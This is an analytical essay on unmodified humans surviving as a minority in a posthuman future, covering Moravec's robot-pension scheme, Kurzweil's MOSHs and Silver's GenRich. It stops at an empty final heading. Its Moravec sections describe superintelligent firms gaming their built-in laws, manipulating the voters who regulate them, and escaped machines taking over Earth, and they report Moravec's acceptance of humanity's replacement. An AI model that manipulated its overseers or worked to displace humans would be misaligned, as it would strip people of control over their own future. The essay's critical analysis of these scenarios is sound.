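# Unmodified humans as a residual population in a posthuman future

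## What it would mean for humans to become a residual population

A residual population is a group of unmodified humans who survive as a minority without control over the wider civilisation. Some writers on the far future expect machines far more capable than people, or genetically engineered people, to run civilisation eventually. Several of them also expect ordinary humans to live on beside these successors in small numbers, protected or merely tolerated. A roboticist, a molecular biologist, economists and philosophers have made versions of this forecast, which appeared earlier in science fiction.

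A baseline human, or unmodified human, is a person whose body and mind have not been altered by enhancement technology. This definition leaves a few borderline cases. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mentions cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear, and the stimulant modafinil as biotechnology already in use. Such cases matter little here because the gap between modified and unmodified people in the forecasts is enormous. A posthuman is a being that descends from humans or was made by them, and whose basic capacities far exceed those of any present human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Transhumanist Values* (2005), similarly describes posthumans as "beings with vastly greater capacities than present human beings have".

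Successors are whatever beings hold most power and resources once humans no longer do. The usual candidates are machines, engineered people and brain emulations, which are working software copies of particular human brains. Posthumans, who are defined by their abilities, would not be successors if they lived under human rule. A reservation is a territory or share of resources that a stronger party sets aside and guarantees for baseline humans. A residual population might live on a reservation, or it might live scattered among its successors without any guarantee.

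A residual population of unmodified humans differs from both extinction and universal enhancement. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) treats both as ways for the human species to end, since it can either die out with no meaningful replacement or turn into life forms different enough that they no longer count as *Homo sapiens*. Universal enhancement could leave no baseline human alive even if every family line flourished. A residual population exists only where enhancement was incomplete.

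The remaining related scenario is a world where baseline humans stay in charge, perhaps with very capable machines working for them. It differs in who has control, and the number of humans can be a misleading guide to that. Ten billion humans living among trillions of machine minds would be a residual population if they had no say in any decision that matters, but a few million humans whom the machines obeyed would not.

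A residual population would still need to be large enough to sustain itself biologically. Baum and colleagues collect estimates of the smallest human group that could last for many generations, which range from 150 to 40,000 people. They think roughly 100 to 500 might be enough in a favourable environment, such as a purpose-built refuge. They doubt that a small group of survivors could avoid a fatal disaster on its own for thousands or millions of years. A strong protector could prevent such disasters or replenish the population, but the humans would then depend on it for their existence as well as their comfort.

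### Living fossils, in biology and in fiction

Biologists call the last members of a once larger group "living fossils". Charles Darwin coined the term in the first edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1859) for unusual freshwater animals such as the platypus and the South American lungfish. He explained that they had "inhabited a confined area" and so had met "less severe competition". Darwin Online's comparison of the editions shows that in 1869 he changed this to less varied, and therefore less severe, competition. On this account, the animals survived because of where they lived, without anyone's protection, and would be safe for as long as stronger rivals stayed away.

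The phrase became popular only after 1938, when a living coelacanth, a large lobe-finned fish, turned up off South Africa. Palaeontologists had known the group only from fossils and thought it had been extinct since the Cretaceous. The coelacanth became the standard example of an animal that had supposedly stopped evolving, though many biologists now think that description is wrong.

Casane and Laurenti's *Why coelacanths are not 'living fossils'* (2013) examined twelve molecular studies relevant to how fast coelacanth genes change. Four concluded that the genome evolves slowly, and all four had assumed from the start that the coelacanth was a living fossil. None of the seven studies that didn't assume this reached that conclusion. Coelacanth bodies have also changed. The living fish is one and a half metres long, three times the length of *Macropoma*, its closest known fossil relative, which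 lived about 70 million years ago. *Macropoma* also had a differently shaped skull, and its swim bladder was bony rather than filled with oil.

Researchers still dispute whether the coelacanth is a "living fossil". Ferrante and Cavin (2025), in *A deep dive into the coelacanth phylogeny*, hold that coelacanth bodies have varied very little over some 410 million years compared with those of other vertebrates. They connect this with the fish's slow life cycle, in which it lives for about a century, matures at around fifty and carries its young for five years. Yet they also describe a burst of strange body forms in the Triassic, and they report that even recent defenders of the label concede that coelacanth DNA has changed at a normal rate for a vertebrate. It is therefore defensible to say that the body plan changed slowly, but not that it stopped changing. *Disparity of cycad leaves dispels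 the living fossil metaphor* (2024) similarly criticizes the metaphor's use for cycads, an old group of seed plants, because it emphasizes apparent stasis and hides a history of extensive diversification.

Humans on a reservation would also go on evolving. Genetic drift, the random change in how common each gene variant is, has a stronger effect in small populations, so a small, isolated human group might change noticeably over a hundred thousand years. Its members would still be baseline humans, since the definition depends on enhancement technology and does not require an unchanging genome. Casane and Laurenti also object that talk of living fossils perpetuates an old picture of life as a ladder of progress, with some living species on lower rungs. Applying the label to humans would imply that their successors stand higher, which may be true but needs an argument.

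The American writer L. Sprague de Camp applied the label "living fossil" to humans in a story of that name, published in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in February 1939. Classics of Science Fiction's *Living Fossil by L. Sprague de Camp* (2019) puts the setting about ten million years ahead. The Jmu, who descend from capuchin monkeys, have taken the place of humans. They have rifles, cameras and balloons, on a planet whose resources humans largely used up. Nawputta, a zoologist who has known humans only from fossils, and his guide Chujee find fresh human bones while exploring the forest around what used to be Pittsburgh. Nawputta soon shoots a man carrying a wooden club, then skins and dissects him to study him. The man's tribe hunts the two Jmu with spears until rifle fire drives it off.

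Nguchoy, a timber scout who wanted a valuable stand of pine for himself, turns out to be responsible for the bones. He had murdered his partner, then killed a human and sent the two scientists into the angry tribe's territory. The scientists take his canoe and leave him to the humans. Nawputta sets off for South America, hoping to have the forest made a preserve before Jmu colonists arrive to cut it down.

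De Camp's humans have survived so far, like Darwin's lungfish, by living where no stronger competitor had come. Once the loggers know about the pine, isolation will no longer protect the humans, and they will need a reservation. Whether they get it depends on the zoologist who has just dissected one of them, and nobody asks the humans what they want.

### Where the outcome falls among forecasts of the future

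Baum and colleagues, a group of fourteen researchers, sort the long-term futures of civilisation into four classes:

- In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is.
- In a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events do it great harm, which may mean extinction or may leave survivors with or without agriculture and industry.
- In a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs in fields such as artificial intelligence or biotechnology put it on a fundamentally different course.
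- In an astronomical trajectory, it spreads beyond Earth.

The classes can overlap, since a breakthrough might lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space. The group considers the status quo the least likely to last. It will end at the latest when the Sun makes Earth uninhabitable, in a few hundred million to a few billion years, which also limits how long any reservation confined to this planet could survive.

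None of the four classes is "humans survive as a powerless minority", because Baum and colleagues define "human civilization" as any civilisation that traces back to the present human population. They expressly include civilisations led by biological or non-biological beings that humans or their descendants engineer. This definition is sensible because human descendants will probably become a different species over very long periods anyway, and it spares the analyst from asking at every step whether a civilisation is still human. But it also means that their curves do not track baseline humans.

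The total population can grow even as the number of baseline humans falls. Suppose that a world of ten billion baseline humans becomes, some centuries later, a world of ten trillion engineered minds and a hundred million baseline humans. The total population has grown a thousandfold, and a graph of it would show a steep, uninterrupted rise. But the number of baseline humans has fallen by 99 per cent, and they now make up one person in a hundred thousand.

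Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their graph unlabeled. It stands for an unspecified measure of total size, and they note that averages across the population, or the degree of inequality within it, might plot differently. In the invented world, an average would show little about unmodified humans, because a hundred million people barely change the mean of ten trillion. A measure of inequality, or of how the worst-off are doing, would be far more likely to reflect their situation. The choice of measure is therefore partly ethical. As the group notes, inequality is especially important in theories that give priority to the less well-off, while other theories place value on the survival and flourishing of humanity whatever its size. Applying the latter view would first require deciding whether engineered successors count as humanity.

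Two further remarks in the paper come close to the residual case. Baum and colleagues allow that civilisation might branch into populations with different trajectories, which recalls co-author Anders Sandberg's forecast that humans will split into several species. They also write, while warning that the idea is controversial, that technology might "outright replace humanity with something superior" and so greatly raise the total value on Earth. If some baseline humans lived on beside the replacement, they would add very little to that total.

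De Camp's story is a useful test of the definition. The Jmu evolved from monkeys, so their civilisation does not trace back to humans, and the tribe near Pittsburgh, which has neither agriculture nor industry, would be the tail end of a catastrophe trajectory. If human engineers had designed the Jmu, the same tribe, living in exactly the same way, would belong to a technological transformation, and the curve might be climbing.

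Bostrom's typology in *The Future of Humanity* also has four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. On a plateau, technology levels off near or somewhat above the present level. These families roughly match the classes used by Baum and colleagues, whose catastrophe class includes extinction and collapse, whose status quo class resembles the plateau, and whose two expansive classes would usually fall under posthumanity.

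Bostrom defines posthumanity as a condition of a whole civilisation. Any one of several changes is enough, including a population above one trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large fraction of people with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum. Since the last of these does not require everyone to have such capacities, a residual population could live in a posthuman world without being reflected in its headline figures. For the residents of a well-run reservation, daily life might look like a plateau.

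His doubts about plateaus bear on whether baseline humans could keep control simply by halting technology. The halt would have to be global and permanent, lasting tens of thousands of years and beyond, with no country or underground movement continuing the research. Worldwide surveillance or mind control might enforce it, but might also change the human condition so deeply that the result counted as posthuman. People who want to remain unmodified on a reservation have an easier task, because they need only refuse enhancement for themselves, provided someone stronger keeps everyone else out.

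Bostrom also does not judge success by whether the species survives. He defines an existential disaster as one that either annihilates intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically cuts its potential for desirable development. The extinction of *Homo sapiens* might not be such a disaster if new forms of intelligent life carried on what people had valued. A sufficiently horrible tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one even if the species survived. Whether the survival of a residual human population averts an existential disaster therefore depends on what else survives with it.

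### Time, and the questions to ask of each case

What humanity's successors care about may change over generations, and this value change could undo a reservation for unmodified humans without anyone breaking a promise. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes a bleak version in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every form of being that people care about. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits evolution favours.

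A singleton could carry out such a policy. This is a world order in which a single decision-maker at the top can prevent threats to its own rule. The result might be lock-in, a state in which values, institutions or a division of power become fixed for a very long time. Lock-in could preserve a miserable settlement for humans as easily as a generous one.

The proposals and forecasts differ a good deal, and four questions help to compare them. Who holds power, and is it one ruler or many competitors? What protects the humans: distance, law, property, or the goodwill of somebody stronger? How much land, wealth, and say over their own future do they lose? What would end the arrangement? In de Camp's forest, the Jmu hold power, and only distance has protected the humans. The humans have lost a continent and any assurance that a passing scientist will not shoot them, and a logging crew could destroy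 what they have left.

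## Moravec's plan to reserve Earth for biological humans

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out in some detail how humans might stay alive and comfortable after machines had overtaken them. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected robots to reason like people by the 2030s and to make human labour superfluous by about 2050. Under his plan, humans would live well on Earth, supported by the machines, and any being that outgrew human limits would have to live in space.

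### A pension that begins at birth

Moravec's plan starts from the problem that full automation would interrupt the circulation of money. Today, people who work in farming and manufacturing spend part of their wages on services, and service workers spend that money on food and goods. If robots do all the farming and manufacturing, the spending on services stops, because robots don't go to restaurants or concerts, and money accumulates in the industries. In the extreme case, which Moravec calls ridiculous, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that no human can afford.

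Shareholders would escape the problem, since they would still collect dividends after the last worker had left. But Moravec doubted that a majority with plenty of free time and the vote would tolerate a small class of hereditary capitalists. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, an automation specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries, so that everyone could live on capital income. Moravec himself proposed using Social Security, the American public pension. Taxes on robot firms would subsidise it, and the government would gradually lower the retirement age to birth. He liked the word "pension" because he was describing "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

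As evidence that people can live this way, Moravec pointed to Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour supported the citizens. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the foreign workers were no more capable than the citizens and the state could send them home, whereas the pensioners in his plan would depend on firms far more intelligent than themselves. He also noted that the only threat to these countries' stability came from poorer neighbours, but in his plan the neighbours, who would live in space, would be stronger than the people on Earth.

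The first weakness he names is in the tax system. Firms would operate globally, but small communities, which he calls tribes, would increasingly set the taxes and share out the proceeds. A tribe that taxed too heavily would drive firms away and lose its income, so he expected tribes to "learn modesty of expectation". It is unclear how modest they would have to become. Two tribes that wanted the same factory would each gain by offering a lower tax rate than the other, and this competition would shrink the pensions in both.

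In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, given while Moravec was still drafting a book on the subject, Moravec said that "a little bit of human collusion" would be necessary. International rules, perhaps under something like the United Nations or the World Bank, could stop the undercutting by requiring any robot firm that settled in a country to pay taxes to the people there. But such rules would need near-universal agreement, and Moravec also predicted that large countries would lose importance and that tribes would grow ever more different from one another.

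### Voters and law-abiding firms

Only humans would vote. Moravec saw no precedent or motive for extending the vote to robots, and he called the vote one of the very few advantages humans would keep. Voters' main job would be to protect their pensions. He had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage". He argued that enslaving a human takes force and indoctrination because humans inherit needs of their own, but an engineer can build a robot that enjoys serving.

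Moravec's plan would start from existing company law, under which a corporation can own property and make contracts but has no right to life. Competitors can drive it out of business, and courts can dissolve it. Fully automated firms would have the same status. Taxes would be their biggest expense and human customers their main source of income, so a firm with nothing people wanted to buy would fail.

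Moravec also wanted the law written into the firm's software. In the corporate mind he imagined, powerful reasoning and simulation modules would plan actions, while much simpler conditioning modules would score the possible outcomes as good or bad. Because the conditioning modules would determine the firm's goals, lawmakers could write rules there that left it with no desire to cheat. Moravec proposed an elaborate version of the "Laws of Robotics" from Isaac Asimov's fiction, which forbid robots to harm people. It might contain the whole of corporate law, with weights to resolve conflicts between provisions.

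Moravec still expected that firms would sometimes find creative interpretations of their laws, so the laws would need a period of tuning. An accident, an unforeseen interaction or human malice could also produce a rogue firm with superhuman intelligence. Police clauses would make law-abiding firms act together against a rogue, by refusing it services or by force. Antitrust clauses would make overgrown firms split into competitors, so none could dominate. Other built-in laws would limit the powers firms could sell to people, since a human without robotic help could do little damage.

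These protections can all fail together. The police clauses work only if the policing firms' own conditioning modules are sound, and a flaw in the common legal code would affect the police as well as the outlaws. The science fiction writer Charles Platt raised a similar objection in *Superhumanism*, his 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*. He said that the police clauses were a second set of rules for robots that broke the first, and that the system still seemed fundamentally unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. Everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws, and he thought this work would occupy the best minds of the twenty-first century.

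The second weakness is that firms could manipulate the people who regulate them. Firms that compete for human customers will build increasingly accurate models of human psychology. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec predicted that they would steer people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers", in the course of doing their job. He was writing about customers, but these people are also the voters who set the taxes and revise the built-in laws. Since tax is a firm's biggest expense, it has a reason to influence how they vote. Lawmakers could ban political persuasion, but they would have to define where advertising ends and persuasion begins, and the firms would understand that boundary far better than the lawmakers would.

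Moravec retold the scheme two years later in *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995), often word for word. He left out the passages on manipulation and on tribes that tax too heavily, and offered no new safeguard against either.

### The escape clause

Residents of Moravec's Earth could improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within "broad human bounds", so they would not all be baseline humans. Someone who refused every alteration would belong to one tribe among many, perhaps one that imitated an earlier period, as the Amish do.

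A person who wanted to exceed the limits, or to become a robot, would have to use what Moravec calls a radical escape clause. They would renounce their legal standing as a human, and with it their subsidised income, their vote, the protection of the corporate police and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space. After that they could do as they liked, "without further help or hindrance from home".

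Moravec presented the plan as a compromise between two dangerous policies. If governments banned radical enhancement, some people would pursue it in secret, and he foresaw "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. If governments allowed it freely, enormously powerful transformed humans might trample the planet, deliberately or by accident. They would be especially dangerous because humans, unlike firms, have no built-in corporate law. He also imagined that voters might let people hedge by leaving one copy on Earth, psychologically altered to prefer staying, while a bolder copy emigrated.

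A legal way out gives ambitious people less reason to fight the limits, which is an advantage over a ban. The drawback is that nobody whose mind came close to those of the firms could ever vote, because anyone that capable would have to leave. The people who stayed would keep supervising machines they understood less and less.

### The Exes

Moravec calls the free inhabitants of space "Exes". Some are ex-humans who have used the escape clause. The others are ex-companies, the space divisions left behind by failed firms.

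Firms would have reason to move their research off the planet because voters would heavily tax large, dangerous facilities on Earth and competition for customers would require ever bigger research projects. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local material and sunlight to grow into a facility of almost any size. While its parent firm survived, the colony would send new product designs home and remain concerned with Earth. If the parent went bankrupt, the colony would have to support itself. It would rarely encounter situations covered by its built-in laws, which ex-humans would lack from the start, and it would gradually rewrite itself without direction from human voters.

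The measures that protect people on Earth would help fill space with beings outside human control. High taxes would drive research off Earth, and the antitrust clauses would preserve competition, which would bankrupt some of the parent firms. The escape clause would add a steady supply of emigrants.

The third weakness is that life among the Exes would be harsh. Space would develop faster than "Earth's tame economy" because it would have fewer rules and more competition. Exes that kept expanding their abilities would absorb those that fell behind, along with their matter, energy and useful ideas. Moravec thought this might routinely happen to humans who waited too long before leaving Earth. He compared late emigrants to newly hatched turtles scrambling across a beach under hungry birds, but thought a few might negotiate good terms of absorption in advance. The severance package would therefore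 lose value every year, giving a cautious person reason to take it early.

Moravec did not think the Exes would be vicious. A human can maintain relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex could remember its dealings with billions, so a known cheat would struggle to find partners. He expected each Ex to keep a constitution of basic principles that it rarely changed. Ex-companies would probably retain much of corporate law, and ex-humans would probably remain decent.

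An Ex's concern for its reputation would protect other Exes much more than people on Earth, because reputation matters among those who can trade or retaliate, and humans could do little of either. An Ex might deal honestly with every other Ex and still take what it wanted from Earth. The Exes' constitutions would also change as more successful variants spread, and nothing in that process would favour those that protected humans.

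As a last line of defence for humans, Moravec suggested extending the firms' police clauses to cover the whole planet. In the 1995 essay he conceded that this would fail, because the "conservative, somewhat backward" robots defending Earth would be helpless once the Exes' expansion reached them. They would be backward because humans had restrained them, while nobody had restrained the Exes.

### What Moravec expected to happen to Earth

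Moravec told Platt that he expected the Exes would then compete mainly through intelligence, turning the material around them into ever smaller and better computing machinery. The region they had converted would spread towards Earth, and eventually they would want the planet too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He put the probability of his projection at 50 per cent or more.

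Moravec gave several reasons for not minding if robots replaced humans. He argued that the robots would be humanity's children, so their success would be no more an extinction than one generation replacing another. Earth was also unsafe in the long run, since a large comet or an unstable Sun could destroy everyone who had stayed. He was also bored with human life as it is, and asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

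His most unusual reason was that the machines would reconstruct past people in simulation. They would be interested in their own origins, as humans are interested in the origins of life, and the simulations would take very little computing power.

*Bodies, Robots, Minds* gives the arithmetic behind this claim. Moravec estimates that a human brain could be encoded in under 10<sup>15</sup> bits. He allows a thousand times more for the body and its surroundings, for a total of 10<sup>18</sup> bits per person and about 10<sup>28</sup> for the whole human population. The Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given mass can hold within a given radius, allows some 10<sup>45</sup> bits in a human body. If engineers could reach that limit, the matter in one person could store everyone now alive about 10<sup>17</sup> times over. On these figures, Earth might continue as a simulation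 in which simulated robots defend simulated biological humans.

The arithmetic shows that humanity's successors could keep humans in this form with a small share of their resources. It doesn't show that they would choose to do so, or that a reconstruction would be the same person as the one who died. The simulated people would also have no say in how they lived. Moravec expected their histories to run many times, sometimes faithfully and sometimes as complete fiction.

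The comparison with children may give a reason to think that something valuable would survive, which is close to Bostrom's test for whether the end of *Homo sapiens* would be an existential disaster. But the comparison is also incomplete, because parents usually die of old age and their children don't need their house for raw material. When Platt asked about the rights of people who didn't welcome these changes, Moravec answered that they would get used to them, and that the market would force nothing on anyone. People would be free to buy a housecleaning robot or not. But the takeover would affect everyone, regardless of what they bought.

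### The 1999 book and the forecasts so far

Moravec's book *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999) keeps the main parts of the scheme. Taxes on robot corporations still pay for generous pensions from birth, according to The Globe and Mail's review. The Exes also remain, according to the review in Analog (1999), as people who tire of idleness, give up their humanity and leave.

In 1993, Moravec expected shareholders to keep their dividends unless voters changed the system. In the book, The Globe and Mail reports, capitalism instead ends within a century because firms that "squander resources by paying their owners" lose to firms that don't. Taxes are then the only way the machines' wealth reaches humans, and they are subject to the same competitive pressure. A firm that pays taxes is at a disadvantage against any firm that avoids them, so the pension is safe only if every competitor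 has to pay.

Moravec was also more open about how long the arrangement would last. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, he writes that people could induce "tame" superintelligences to support them "for a while". But he says the future belongs to the "wild" ones, and that humans should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The reservation is therefore a comfortable end for the human species rather than a permanent home.

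His timetable has a mixed record. He told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to match humans by the mid-1980s. In 1993 he forecast four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade:

| Period | Main new ability | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | General-purpose movement, perception and handling of objects | Late: robots clean floors, move warehouse stock and drive taxis, but most do one kind of job |
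| 2010–2020 | Learning from their own experience | Partly met: robots learn some skills this way, but few go on learning in people's homes |
| 2020–2030 | Practising tasks in simulation and imitating others | Largely met in research, less so in products |
| 2030–2040 | Reasoning and understanding ordinary language | Early: software already does both, mostly without a robot body |

Moravec's forecasts of computing power held up better than his forecasts of what robots would be able to do. He thought the first generation would need 1,000 million instructions per second and the second 30,000 million. Ordinary processors reached both levels on time, but robots with the matching abilities did not arrive with them. In a published exchange (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson had objected that if a lack of encoded knowledge was holding the field back, machine abilities need not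 keep pace with processor speed. Moravec replied that he was "better at making up ideas than fighting for them". By December 1999, in *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, at 100 trillion instructions per second, up from his 1993 estimate of ten trillion for a whole brain.

Machines that reason well have arrived before machines that can tidy a kitchen, and this change in order matters more to Moravec's scheme than the delays. He expected people to spend three decades with robots that had minds like those of reptiles, mammals and monkeys before they met one that could reason like a person, which would have given them a long time to practise designing conditioning modules.

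### Kurzweil's Mostly Original Substrate Humans

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a residual population with no territory of its own. He forecasts that by 2099, people who exist as software will vastly outnumber those who still think with biological neurons, most of whom will have brain implants. He calls the unenhanced remainder "Mostly Original Substrate Humans", or MOSHs. Kurzweil presents much of this as a conversation between himself in 1999 and Molly, a fictional woman who has long since moved her mind into software.

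Kurzweil mentions the law that protects the MOSHs only briefly. Molly says that her kind respect them, and adds that "we're required to, since the grandfather legislation". A grandfather clause lets people who already have a certain status keep it when the rules change. This one protects native minds as part of a wider programme to preserve the successors' heritage. It also covers the Florence Manifesto movement, whose members are committed to staying unenhanced. He attaches no land, income or vote to this protection, and doesn't explain who enforces it.

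Moravec's humans have stronger formal rights, since they keep Earth, a pension and the sole right to vote. Kurzweil's MOSHs have the goodwill of a majority that regards them as ancestors, and legal protection that the majority could presumably repeal. But in Kurzweil's future, enhanced and unenhanced people share a society, so there is no equivalent of Moravec's Exes, who are banished from Earth and grow stronger elsewhere with no obligations to the people they left behind.

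MOSHs, who have no implants, can't take a meaningful part in conversations with people who have them, and Molly says that anyone doing serious work has to be "on the other side". Her friends compose music simple enough for a MOSH to follow, but they write it for one another and treat the limits of the old brain as an artistic constraint. Playing it to MOSHs strikes her as a novel idea, because they are "not that easy to find anymore".

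Unenhanced humans also barely figure in the official statistics. The authorities in 2099 count computation instead of people. Total computation has reached about 10<sup>55</sup> calculations per second, and an unenhanced brain manages about 10<sup>16</sup>, so ten billion such brains would contribute one part in 10<sup>29</sup>.

It is also uncertain who belongs to the group. In Kurzweil's account, Molly hears a discussion leader from the Florence Manifesto movement speak so well that she is convinced the woman has a secret implant. Kurzweil mentions no penalty for this. Under Moravec's rules, the woman would lose her vote, her income and her home on Earth if an implant took her past the human limits. She would therefore have a strong reason to hide it, and someone would have to inspect people's brains to detect it.

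## Silver's division of humanity into the gene-enriched and the Naturals

Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines, or people who had become software, to overtake ordinary humans, whereas the molecular biologist Lee Silver expected genetically improved people to do so. In *Remaking Eden* (1997), he described how parents who paid for genetic improvements could eventually split humanity into two species. Times Higher Education's *It's not the meek who will inherit* (1998) gives the scenario in his own words.

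Silver's scenario takes place in Washington in May 2350. The United States still exists and its old racial divisions have mostly disappeared, but every American now belongs to one of two classes. The "GenRich", or gene-enriched, are 10 per cent of the population and carry synthetic genes made in laboratories. The other 90 per cent are "Naturals", or unmodified humans. GenRich children inherit their parents' synthetic genes and receive new ones shortly after conception, so the improvements accumulate. GenRich families specialise as athletes, scientists, musicians or businessmen.

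The GenRich control the economy, the media, entertainment and the knowledge industry. Naturals work as labourers and low-paid service staff, and their state schools teach only the basic skills for those jobs. In the twenty-second and twenty-third centuries, some Natural families could still afford to move their children into the upper class, but by 2350 few can.

A survey of the few mixed couples then finds that 90 per cent are infertile, mainly because their genes are incompatible. The scientists in the scenario predict that by the end of the third millennium the two classes will be separate species and will have as much romantic interest in each other as humans today have in chimpanzees.

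### A powerless majority

The Naturals of 2350 are too numerous to be a residual population, but they have already lost control of the wider civilisation, which shows that a group can become obsolete long before it becomes small. Unlike the pensioners in Moravec's plan, the Naturals still work, but they depend on employers who could replace them if machines became cheaper. Moravec's pensioners have an income by right and are the only people who can vote.

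If Silver's United States is still a democracy, nine in ten voters are Naturals, and they could tax the GenRich heavily or make the state pay for enhancement. Silver instead describes funding for state schools declining for three centuries. For that to happen, the majority would have to lose its real voting power, or the GenRich would have to use their control of the media to persuade Naturals to vote against their own interests.

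The Naturals would become a small minority only if many more of them had their children enhanced or the GenRich had far more children. If a tenth of Natural families had their children enhanced in every generation after 2350, and both classes had equally large families, Naturals would fall from 90 per cent of the population to about 6 per cent by 3000. If movement between the classes stopped, as Silver expects, they could remain a powerless majority indefinitely.

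### Could the classes become separate species by 3000?

Silver supports his forecast with the history of dogs. He writes that people who knew nothing of genetics bred grey wolves into French poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations. At 25 years per generation, however, his scenario allows only 14 generations between 2000 and 2350, and 40 by 3000. Dogs also remain one species and can still have fertile offspring with wolves. The comparison supports his claim that the GenRich could look and behave very differently, but it weakens his claim about infertility.

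Neanderthals provide another comparison. As Kornienko (2025) notes in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, two present-day humans differ at about 3 million positions in their DNA, and a human and a Neanderthal differed at roughly three times as many. Humans and Neanderthals had been separate for roughly 400,000 years when they first interbred, yet some of their children were fertile. She thinks enhancement is very unlikely to introduce even 6 million differences.

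Marriage between the classes would also slow their divergence. Population geneticists measure how far groups have diverged with a number called F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them. It is 0 if every gene variant is equally common in both groups, and 1 if the groups share no variants at the places where they differ. A standard approximation is:

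F<sub>ST</sub> ≈ 1/(4Nm + 1)

Here N is the number of breeding individuals in each group and m is the fraction of them who arrive from outside each generation, so Nm is the number of migrants per generation. In Silver's world, a migrant would be a Natural who married into a GenRich family and had an ordinary number of children there, or the reverse.

With one migrant per generation, F<sub>ST</sub> settles at 1/5, or 0.20. With ten, it settles at 1/41, or about 0.024, well below the figure of roughly 0.1 for human populations from different continents, who are fully fertile with one another. The result doesn't depend on the size of the groups, because in a larger group each migrant makes less difference but random genetic drift is also weaker, and the two effects cancel. Ten fertile marriages per generation in the whole country would therefore keep the classes similar across most of their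 DNA. If 90 per cent of mixed couples were infertile, it would take about a hundred mixed couples per generation to produce ten fertile marriages.

The formula assumes many groups of equal and constant size that exchange migrants at random. It also assumes that mutation is negligible, that neither natural selection nor parental choice favours particular genes, and that migration and drift have had time to balance. Silver's scenario has two groups of very unequal size, deliberate genetic changes and only 40 generations. The short time makes drift even less important. If the GenRich had 10,000 breeding members and never married out, drift would raise F<sub>ST</sub> to only about 0.002 by the year 3000.

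Deliberate changes matter much more. Parents could put a valuable gene back into their children whenever intermarriage had removed it, so the classes could differ greatly in ability while most of their DNA stayed the same. Engineering could also cause infertility directly. In *Liberation Biology*, an interview with Reason, Silver predicted that within two or three decades scientists would build artificial chromosomes carrying "gene packs" of 30 to 100 genes and insert them into human embryos. Some would shut down natural genes, and others would replace their functions.

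A GenRich parent with two copies of such a chromosome would pass one to each child, and a Natural parent would pass on none. The single copy might shut down the natural genes from both parents but make only half the normal amount of their replacements. If the embryo needed the full amount, it would die. Engineers might also rearrange the ordinary chromosomes. A mixed child would then inherit two sets that didn't match, and might be unable to make healthy sperm or eggs, because making them requires matching chromosomes to pair up. Either barrier to interbreeding could appear in one generation, whatever the size of the population.

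Kornienko accepts that large structural changes to chromosomes could make two groups incompatible, but thinks they would require a government that controlled reproduction, because parents would have no reason to choose changes that brought their child some risk and no benefit. This is a good argument against the idea that someone would create a new species on purpose. In Silver's scenario, however, the infertility between the two groups is accidental, and parents might accept a hidden incompatibility that came with a package of enhancements they wanted.

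Her other objection, which is harder for Silver to answer, is that different parents would choose different traits, so the enhanced would have no common set of genes to separate them from everyone else. Silver's GenRich athletes and scientists have different synthetic genes, so they might be as infertile with one another as with Naturals. He does give all GenRich a shared core of genes for health and general ability, which could prevent them from breeding with Naturals if it sat on a standard artificial chromosome. But parents who already conceive in clinics could also pay to have the incompatibility overcome there. A complete split by 3000 is therefore possible but unlikely, and the GenRich could run the economy without becoming a separate species.

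### Why Silver thought bans would fail

Silver considers the objection that governments could control reproductive technology as they have controlled nuclear weapons. He replies that a nuclear weapon costs billions of dollars and needs materials that governments guard, while a clinic needs only precision medical tools, small laboratory equipment and simple chemicals, and could operate as a small business anywhere in the world. If one country banned the service, parents would go to another. He also thinks the demand would come from parents who want their children to succeed, rather than from a state like the one in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

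The physicist Freeman Dyson responded to Silver's argument about cost in an essay on Beliefnet. He accepted that genetic enhancement would begin as a luxury, but pointed out that telephones, cars and televisions did too, and that new technologies usually take about fifty years to become affordable. He also expected many countries to provide enhancement as a public service, and hoped that public outrage would end any hereditary division elsewhere, as it had ended slavery. Silver later changed his mind about cost, which removes the main reason to expect the split to follow wealth.

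Cheap enhancement would also change who remained unmodified. Silver's Naturals are mostly people who couldn't afford enhancement. If it were free to every family, the Naturals would mainly be people who refused it on principle, and there would probably be far fewer of them. Dyson's solution to the class division could therefore produce a true residual population sooner than Silver's free market would.

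Dyson agreed with Silver about the more distant future. He expected humanity to divide into many species by philosophy and way of life as well as wealth. He found it hard to imagine several human species living peacefully on one crowded planet, and thought some would have to emigrate into space while others stayed behind. Moravec proposed a similar arrangement, but with a law compelling the transformed to leave.

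### A treaty to protect the "endangered human"

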